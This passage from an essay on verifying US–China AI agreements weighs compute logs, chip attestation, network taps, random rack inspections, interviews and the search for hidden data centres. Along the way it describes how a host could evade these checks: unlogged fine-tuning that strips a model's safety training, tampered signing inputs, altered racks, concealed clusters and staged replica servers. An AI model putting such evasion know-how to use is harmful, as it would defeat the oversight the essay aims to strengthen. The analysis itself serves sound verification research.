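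The fine-tuning job in the table, which might be enough to remove a model's safety behaviour, needs about 208 chip-hours. Even if the logs accounted for 99.9% of the month's work, the remaining 7,200 chip-hours would be enough to run that job more than 30 times. No realistic improvement in the logs would make the unexplained share small enough to rule it out. Comparing the fingerprints of the tested and released weights, as described earlier, is a more practical check.

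The amount of unexplained work also grows with the number of chips. In a country with a million monitored chips, 5% of the work is equivalent to the output of 50,000 chips, which could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about two months.

A 95% share may be optimistic. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log all their chip-hours by type of work and have an outside auditor verify the totals. They do not think the basic version would withstand serious attempts to cheat, but they argue that additional measures could keep the error at about 6% even under strong pressure.

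Their example company accounts also list 7% of computing power as idle because of spare chips, breakdowns and new racks not yet in use. That is more than the total unexplained share in the calculation above. A log of jobs cannot show that a chip without a job was switched off. A current sensor could, and doing so is easier than telling two kinds of training apart.

The developer may also have overstated the explained 95%. If the declared jobs needed only nine-tenths of the time claimed for them, the developer would have another 684,000 chip-hours to spare, nearly twice the unexplained amount. The verifier therefore has to judge how long each job should have taken, which requires a good idea of how efficiently the developer works.

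### What outsiders guessed about Claude

Outsiders have not been good at judging how much compute was used to train AI models. In December 2026, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Some of these models had advanced the frontier. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high.

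Analysts could use the models, test them and compare their prices, but did not have the training records. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that the leading laboratories usually keep their training compute figures secret for competitive reasons. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing them had a downside for the company, but that the issue had become too important to keep them private. A foreign intelligence agency might have done better than the analysts, but the episode still suggests that a verifier cannot work out a developer's training compute from its products.

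A verifier who overestimates how much compute a run needs helps a dishonest developer. If the verifier expects a run to take 2 × 10²⁶ operations when it takes 10²⁶, the developer can declare the larger number without arousing suspicion. At the speed assumed above, this would free about 69 million chip-hours for something else.

The disclosure also affects how large an unmonitored cluster has to be before it matters. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN called the disclosure bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring computing power, because trailing developers with unmonitored chips may be closer to dangerous capabilities than people had assumed. Another user replied that the disclosure refers only to "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest ones may have used more. McCandlish said that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss capable models, and that Anthropic had favoured 10²⁵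 since June. The 500 unexplained chips would need about 19 months to perform 10²⁵ operations.

### When the host owns the machines

A chip's signature is good evidence only if the host cannot obtain the signing key or change what the chip signs. Attackers with physical possession have defeated some commercial secure hardware. The host of an AI data centre has its chips for years, can buy more to experiment on, and may have help from a government laboratory. If the host defeats the chips' protections, the verifier abroad will see valid signatures on false statements and have no way to tell.

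Confidential computing usually faces a milder threat than treaty verification would. A hospital that rents computers from a cloud company wants to keep the company's staff away from its data, and the company has a reputation to lose. Under a treaty, the machine's owner may have the strongest reason to break its protections. *OVIG* calls hardware attestation an "important but incomplete trust boundary" even for ordinary outsourced training.

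Chips with better security would help, but only slowly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that manufacturers can rarely repair a flaw in hardware after they have sold it. Replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Security features can also slow a chip down or delay its release, so manufacturers have a commercial reason to neglect them. China might also suspect a hidden weakness in chips designed in America, and American officials would be unlikely to trust attestations from a chip designed and made in China.

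It therefore matters who can reach the machines and what evidence they would leave. Shavit argues that most physical attacks damage a chip in ways a later inspection could find, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging, so the verifier would combine remote reports with physical checks of a random sample. If the host did not want foreigners in its data centre, it could remove the storage and send the selected chips to a neutral site, much as IAEA inspectors used to send seals back to headquarters.

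Putting the monitoring in separate devices would also reduce reliance on the host's chips. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, which record samples of the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. Both countries could examine the designs, and a simple device is easier to secure than a chip built for maximum speed. On-chip features, network taps and sensors are three of the report's six separate layers of verification. The other three depend on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. The report concludes that determined hosts could probably get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The devices would also be in the host's building, so they too have a custody problem.

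The trusted cluster has the smallest custody problem, because it needs far fewer chips and both sides guard them. A verifier could use it without trusting any chip in the developer's data centre. The developer would send the hash of its finished model abroad and later bring the weights to the cluster. The verifier would then confirm that the hash matched and run the safety tests itself. This would provide strong evidence about the model the developer declared, but people from both countries would have to be in the same building to guard the cluster.

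## Whether remote tools can replace inspectors' presence

Anyone who wants to verify a foreign AI laboratory without sending people there has to defend something like this argument:

1. Everything the verifier needs to check leaves a digital trace.
2. The trace reaches the verifier unaltered.
3. The trace is complete.
4. The verifier can direct its attention as freely from abroad as it could on site.
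5. The host cannot cut the link without the verifier noticing and the host paying a price.

If all five premises hold, a visit adds nothing the verifier needs. None of them has to hold perfectly, because inspectors on site miss things too. The value of a visit depends on how much better an inspector would do on site, which varies considerably by premise.

### Does everything leave a digital trace?

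Training and testing are computations, so they leave records almost by default. Negotiators can also word the obligations so that these records show whether a party has complied. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post from a company that builds verification hardware, gives examples of suitable claims: that certain chips only run finished models, that the model on them has passed certain tests, or that training follows agreed code and data. All of these claims concern files and chips rather than anyone's intentions.

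But some important information at a laboratory is never written down. A manager can tell a team in person to train the model on questions very like the ones in the agreed test, and the records will then show an ordinary dataset with an ordinary name. A remote verifier could still detect this by comparing the training examples with the test questions, but the developer would have to share those examples, which are among the things it most wants to protect.

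The premise is therefore mostly true of the required training and tests, though they are still hard to check. Lui (2026) writes in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* that verifying training is arguably more demanding than confirming that chips only run permitted models. Because an agreement on safety training requires the developer to train, it can't rely on the easier check.

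### Does the trace arrive unaltered?

Hashes, signatures and fresh random numbers can reveal almost any change made to data after a device captures it. Anthropic suggests that proofs of which model produced an answer could become one tool for checking compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

The weak point comes earlier, when the data is captured, because the device will sign false input if the host feeds it any. The best defence is to capture the data at a point the host cannot avoid. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device with taps on the network traffic into and out of a cluster of chips. Somebody still has to check the raw evidence it produces of what the cluster did. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* separates capture from checking by having network taps capture the evidence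 and the verifier later examine a random sample of records, fixed in advance, on computers with no outside connection.

These designs would make the premise much more plausible, but someone has to attach the tap to the right cable and make sure there is no second cable. The reply therefore supports reducing the number of visits, but not eliminating them.

### Is the trace complete?

If a verifier knows about a cluster, it could feasibly confirm that the logs include at least all the large training runs. The chip-hour calculation limits how much computation the logs could omit, and a gateway device might record traffic that the developer failed to log. The logs could still omit short jobs, including ones that could undo a model's safety training.

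Clusters that the verifier has never heard of are the harder problem, because honest records from the declared sites cannot rule them out. This is an example of what Harack and colleagues call the asymmetric burden of proof for negative claims.

A defender of remote verification can fairly point out that inspectors face the same difficulty. The IAEA has both inspectors and cameras, and it still often cannot confirm that a state has declared everything. So the premise is false, but that favours visits only to the extent that they help find what the host has not declared.

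### Can the verifier look wherever it likes?

A remote verifier may have more freedom than a visiting inspector when examining records. It can search a year of job records in seconds, follow up a suspicion at any hour, and resume the next day without applying for a visa.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate ways of checking that exported chips are where they should be. They rate on-site inspections high for effectiveness, but give only a medium rating to fixed video cameras and to tours in which an auditor directs an employee with a camera. These ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's own judgements, and they concern where chips are, which is easier to check than what the chips compute.

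Better equipment would narrow the gap between remote and in-person inspection. Avellar and Grunewald suggest cameras with a built-in identity certificate, each placed in view of another that would record any tampering. The agreement could also treat an unexplained refusal to open a door as a failed check. But a verifier without a right to visit could not then send a team, as the FDA can.

### Can the host cut the link?

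The verifier will notice a lost connection within seconds, but getting monitoring restored is harder. When Iran and North Korea ended the IAEA's monitoring, the agency could report this but had no power to make them resume it.

One way to deter a host from cutting the link is to build the penalty into the chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes chips that slow down or stop unless another party regularly renews a certificate, so a host that cut the link would lose the use of its own data centre. But governments may refuse to give a rival that power, as noted earlier, and chips without the feature would keep working.

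A better reply is that expelling inspectors is no harder for a host country than cutting cables. North Korea removed both the inspectors and the cameras. The strong form of the premise is false, but stationing inspectors in the country would not make it true. In both cases, the deterrent is how other countries will respond if the host ends the checks.

### Three tools against seven functions

The table rates the three tools against the seven things that presence lets a verifier do. The ratings are rough judgements based on the precedents. They assume a host that may want to deceive the verifier, equipment that works as designed, and a login that covers every system named in the agreement.

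| Function of presence | Live feeds | Read-only access | Tamper-evident logs and attestation | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to look | Partly; the host's staff carry the camera | Well, within connected systems | Partly; the verifier picks which entries to open | Well for records, partly for rooms |
| Sensing directly | Partly; sight and some sound | No | Partly; readings from the chips | Partly |
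| Arriving unannounced | Partly; fixed cameras always run, but a tour needs a guide | Well | Well; recording never stops | Well for records, poorly for rooms |
| Talking to staff privately | Poorly | No | No | Poorly |
| Taking samples | No | Records only | Records only | Records only |
| Noticing the unexpected | Partly | Partly | Poorly | Partly |
| Installing and checking instruments | Poorly; one camera can watch another | No | Partly; devices can report some faults | Poorly |

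For digital records, combining cameras, remote logins and machine logs is about as good as a visit and sometimes better, since a visitor to an AI laboratory also spends much of the time reading a screen. For other evidence, combining tools helps less than one might hope, because the same host controls the building that holds the cameras, the network that carries the login and the machines that write the logs. One well-placed deception could therefore defeat all three.

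### Private conversations

Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes would probably work for checking many kinds of claims about models and how companies develop them. Most of the technical methods in their report need years of research before they can be used. An engineer who remembers an unregistered training run can expose it even if all the company's logs appear to be in order.

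The interviews have to be private, but a verifier could meet staff away from the laboratory, at its embassy or in a third country. The UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors in Iraq a right of this kind in 2002, including permission to bring witnesses' families out, but the inspectors hardly used it before the war. An interview abroad protects witnesses from eavesdropping, but they may still be at risk if they go home afterwards. A government that refuses to admit inspectors may also refuse to let its engineers travel.

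Choosing interviewees at random gives them some protection, because being invited is then no sign that they know anything. Suppose five of a laboratory's 200 technical staff know about a hidden project, and the verifier interviews 40 of the 200. There is about a 68% chance that at least one of the five is interviewed. But most people in that position would keep quiet. If each has a one-in-five chance of speaking up, the verifier's chance of hearing about the project falls to about 18%.

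Even an 18% chance could worry a government that was thinking about cheating, particularly if the interviews happened every few months. The chance would probably be close to zero on a video call from the office, because the witness cannot know who is listening. Better cameras or logs would not change that. A remote scheme could include confidential reporting channels, but Wasil and colleagues warn that the host might block them.

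### Surprise

Remote tools are better than visits for surprise checks of records. The verifier can log in without notice, and a developer that has already sent its hashes abroad cannot alter last month's entries undetected, even with warning. A visit would also rarely catch a short job in progress, since a 25-minute fine-tuning run would have ended a day or more before inspectors landed.

In-person visits are better for inspecting rooms and equipment, because the host can plan around a fixed camera. A short-notice video tour gives the host less time to prepare, but one of the host's employees still leads it.

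Avellar and Grunewald describe a method that keeps some of the surprise of an unannounced inspection without requiring a visit. The verifier picks chips at random by serial number, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby embassy or consulate. An owner whose chips have gone abroad will struggle to meet the deadline. The disruption should be small, since operators in one study of 1,056 data-centre chips replaced about 0.45% a year anyway because of faults. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective but warn that an owner might move a serial number to a different chip or send in a replica.

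In an AI agreement, the same method would give the verifier a hardware sample, which none of the three tools can do. The verifier could examine the chip for signs that someone had tried to extract its signing key. However, the owner chooses which chip to send and has up to two days with it first. If an inspector arrived unannounced and pulled a chip from a running machine, the owner could not choose the chip or prepare it beforehand.

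### The search for undeclared equipment

A verifier looking for hidden chips has to find the building before anyone can visit it, so the search starts from a distance even if the agreement allows inspections. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre outsiders can detect, with size measured in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

A data centre with about 10,000 H100s draws 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual on a building of its size. An automatic classifier of satellite images found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. A centre with 1,000 H100s has the sort of cooling equipment that hospitals and supermarkets use, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

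Those figures assume that nobody is trying to hide a data centre. Wasil and colleagues mention that someone could put it underground, pump its heat into a large body of water, or build it inside a power station to disguise its electricity use. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that they cannot rule out someone hiding 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though the larger number would be difficult to hide. At the speed assumed in the earlier chip-hour calculation, 10,000 hidden chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in about a month and 10²⁶ in nine or ten months.

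Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips to be more reliable than hunting for secret buildings, because few companies make advanced chips and a verifier can follow each one from the factory. But many chips are already out of sight. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data that trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. They think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to one estimate quoted by Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

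Remote location checks help when a chip's owner cooperates and the chip is online, since a chip that never connects to the network gives no location. Nvidia has a tool of this kind. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the tool is accurate to about 20 miles at best. It could therefore show that a chip had left the country, but not that it had moved to an undeclared building across town.

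Inspectors' presence becomes valuable once they have a suspicion to follow up. Inspectors with a right of entry can find out in an afternoon whether a warehouse with too many chillers holds frozen food or AI chips. At declared sites, they can compare the building with its plans. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* borrows this check from the IAEA to make sure that a data centre has no hidden room with a second cluster.

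Regular visits to declared sites do little for the wider search. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the IAEA's early reliance on mechanical inspections of facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency had inspectors in the country, but at the wrong places. For that wider search, an AI verifier would need the right to visit places the host did not list, which is probably the right a host would be least willing to grant.

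### What visits cost, and what they miss

Hosts have good reasons to keep inspectors out. Belfield writes that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control during the Cold War, and that in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the biological weapons treaty because they feared losing trade secrets. An inspector in an AI laboratory might learn the layout of a cluster or the names of people worth recruiting. Some of these fears are excuses, but the verifier's government would be tempted to send spies. Visits are also expensive and sometimes dangerous. The IAEA pulled its inspectors out of Iran for their own safety.

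Hosts can stage visits too. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary of the indictment, the scheme put non-working replica servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers on display for an inspection, because the real ones had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check people's credentials against a list sent in advance, test that the machines work, and look for tampered labels. A remote location check would have had an advantage here, because a dummy server can't answer a signed message.

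The best argument for a remote regime may be political. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, finds warnings for AI in the history of arms control, beginning with the talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests in early 1963. The United States wanted seven inspections a year to investigate suspicious tremors, the Soviet Union offered three, and they never agreed. That summer they instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor from outside the other's territory. Both went on testing underground for decades.

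A government might reasonably prefer a remote regime that its rival accepts to inspections that its rival refuses. Suppose inspections would catch 80% of violations but have only a 20% chance of being accepted, while remote checks would catch 40% and have a 60% chance. The chance of agreeing on a regime that would catch a given violation is then 16% with inspections and 24% with remote checks.

The numbers are invented, and the comparison leaves out the harm done by false reassurance. Under the remote regime, 60% of violations go unnoticed, and the verifier's government may be worse off wrongly believing that the other side is complying than it would be with no deal. A remote regime is therefore most attractive if negotiators do what their predecessors did in 1963 and limit the promises to what they can check from outside. An AI agreement of that kind would be much narrower. It might cover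 the behaviour of models on public sale and leave out what laboratories do internally.

### Positions in the AI literature

Outright advocates of remote-only verification are hard to find, but an article in Lawfare comes close. It argues that cryptography would let the United States and China verify each other's compliance with an AI treaty without giving up secrets. One side runs an agreed program on its private data. The other sees only the result, but can be certain that it is valid and that the right program ran on the right data.

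The technique addresses the fear of espionage better than any inspection could, but "the right data" means only the data that both sides have specified. Cryptographic proofs, such as a proof that a model passed a test, cover only models that the developer has committed to.

Other writers put physical access first. Scher and Thiergart would often use it where technical methods are not ready. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would gather AI chips into declared facilities, where inspectors and monitoring could confirm that the chips were present and what they were doing. It notes that START I involved hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. It also allows that future chips might make remote governance possible, which would remove the need to gather them together. Koopmanschap and Barten would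 likewise start with continuous physical access for inspectors, and would switch off any hardware whose use nobody could verify.

Belfield suggests a narrower role for visits. To protect trade secrets, inspectors might only check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the remote monitoring. He offers this as an example of a careful design, and treats fuller inspections with staff interviews as a possible long-term goal. He notes that the IAEA had existed for thirteen years before its members settled on a model inspection agreement. He also thinks an international AI agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China, so his proposal does not mainly address the problem of checking a rival.

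Harack and colleagues describe a workable scheme that uses special-purpose verification hardware inside data centres and a separate data centre, verified by both sides, that can run computations without exposing secrets. The scheme needs little routine access to the developer's offices, but people have to install the hardware and verify the separate data centre. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) likewise assumes inspection access when it calls for affordable ways to check hardware without revealing secrets. It also recommends setting up an incomplete system early, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly once governments want to.

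Most recent proposals combine methods. Shih and colleagues, a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, treat oversight, proofs and infrastructure as complementary means of verification. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists tamper-resistant audit trails, hardware checks and protection for whistleblowers, and warns that developers' own reports do not remove the need for outside verification. Amodo has a commercial interest in technical tools but still recommends combining them with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits. It reports that another company, Lucid Computing, has set up racks of AI servers for a government-funded team to attack. According to Amodo, the team will publish its failures as well as its successes, which would be more informative than any table of ratings.

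Almost all writers, then, expect people to visit the site at least once, if only to install the equipment. They disagree about how often visitors should return and how much visitors should see.

### One visit to install, others to check

A combined scheme could start with an installation visit. Inspectors would count the chips, compare the building with its plans, and fit cameras, network taps and current sensors. They would also need to be present while permitted work is recorded to train each sensor's monitor, because the host could secretly run training during the recording, and this may cause no unusual alarms later. Omissions are easier to notice. Kimpson found that when the recording left out idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle.

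During the same visit, the inspectors could limit what some of the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart favour restricting the connections of a group of, say, 128 chips so that the group can answer users' requests but cannot contribute efficiently to a large training run. Fewer chips would then need close monitoring for large runs. The group could still do fine-tuning, and its 128 chips could finish the 208-chip-hour job described earlier in under two hours.

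After the visit, the instruments would send their data abroad, the developer would send its hashes, and analysts would compare the two. The agreement could require the developer to bring each finished model to a jointly guarded cluster for its safety tests. Inspectors would then return to the data centre only if a random draw selected it or something went wrong.

On a random visit, the inspectors would randomly choose which racks to examine only after they arrived. If the host has altered 1% of the racks, for example by bypassing a sensor, the chance that 300 chosen racks are all unaltered is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of picking at least one altered rack. Five teams spending 15 minutes on each rack could examine all 300 in two days.

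That calculation suits a large site. A data centre with 10,000 chips, at 32 to a rack, has only about 313 racks, so 300 checks would cover nearly all of them. If the host had altered three racks, inspectors would need to examine about 200 for the same 95% chance of finding at least one. If inspectors fail to recognise half of the alterations they see, the chance of success from 300 checks at the large site falls from 95% to about 78%.

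A clever host would alter as little as possible. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, or 3,125 racks, 300 checks have less than a 10% chance of including one particular rack. That rack's 32 chips could run the 208-chip-hour job in six and a half hours. Random visits are a good defence against widespread tampering, but to catch a single altered rack the verifier would have to rely more on the jointly guarded tests, comparing the tested weights with the released ones, and the chance that an engineer will reveal the tampering.

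The rules for triggering a visit should allow for some instrument failures. If a site has 500 instruments and each works 99.9% of the time, as the IAEA reports for its own, an average of 0.5 instruments will be out of action at any given time. Sending a team for every failure would be impractical. The agreement could instead require a visit when two instruments covering the same racks fail together, when a gap lasts more than a few hours, or when the logs don't match the sensor readings. The visit would have to follow within days, so the inspectors would need visas in advance and preferably an office in the country.

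None of these percentages applies to undeclared sites. The 95% depends on every rack having a chance of selection, but the inspectors draw their 300 from the racks the host has shown them. A rack in an unlisted building has no chance of selection, however many they check. A host that moved its secret work there could leave every declared rack untouched, and the inspectors would truthfully report finding no tampering.
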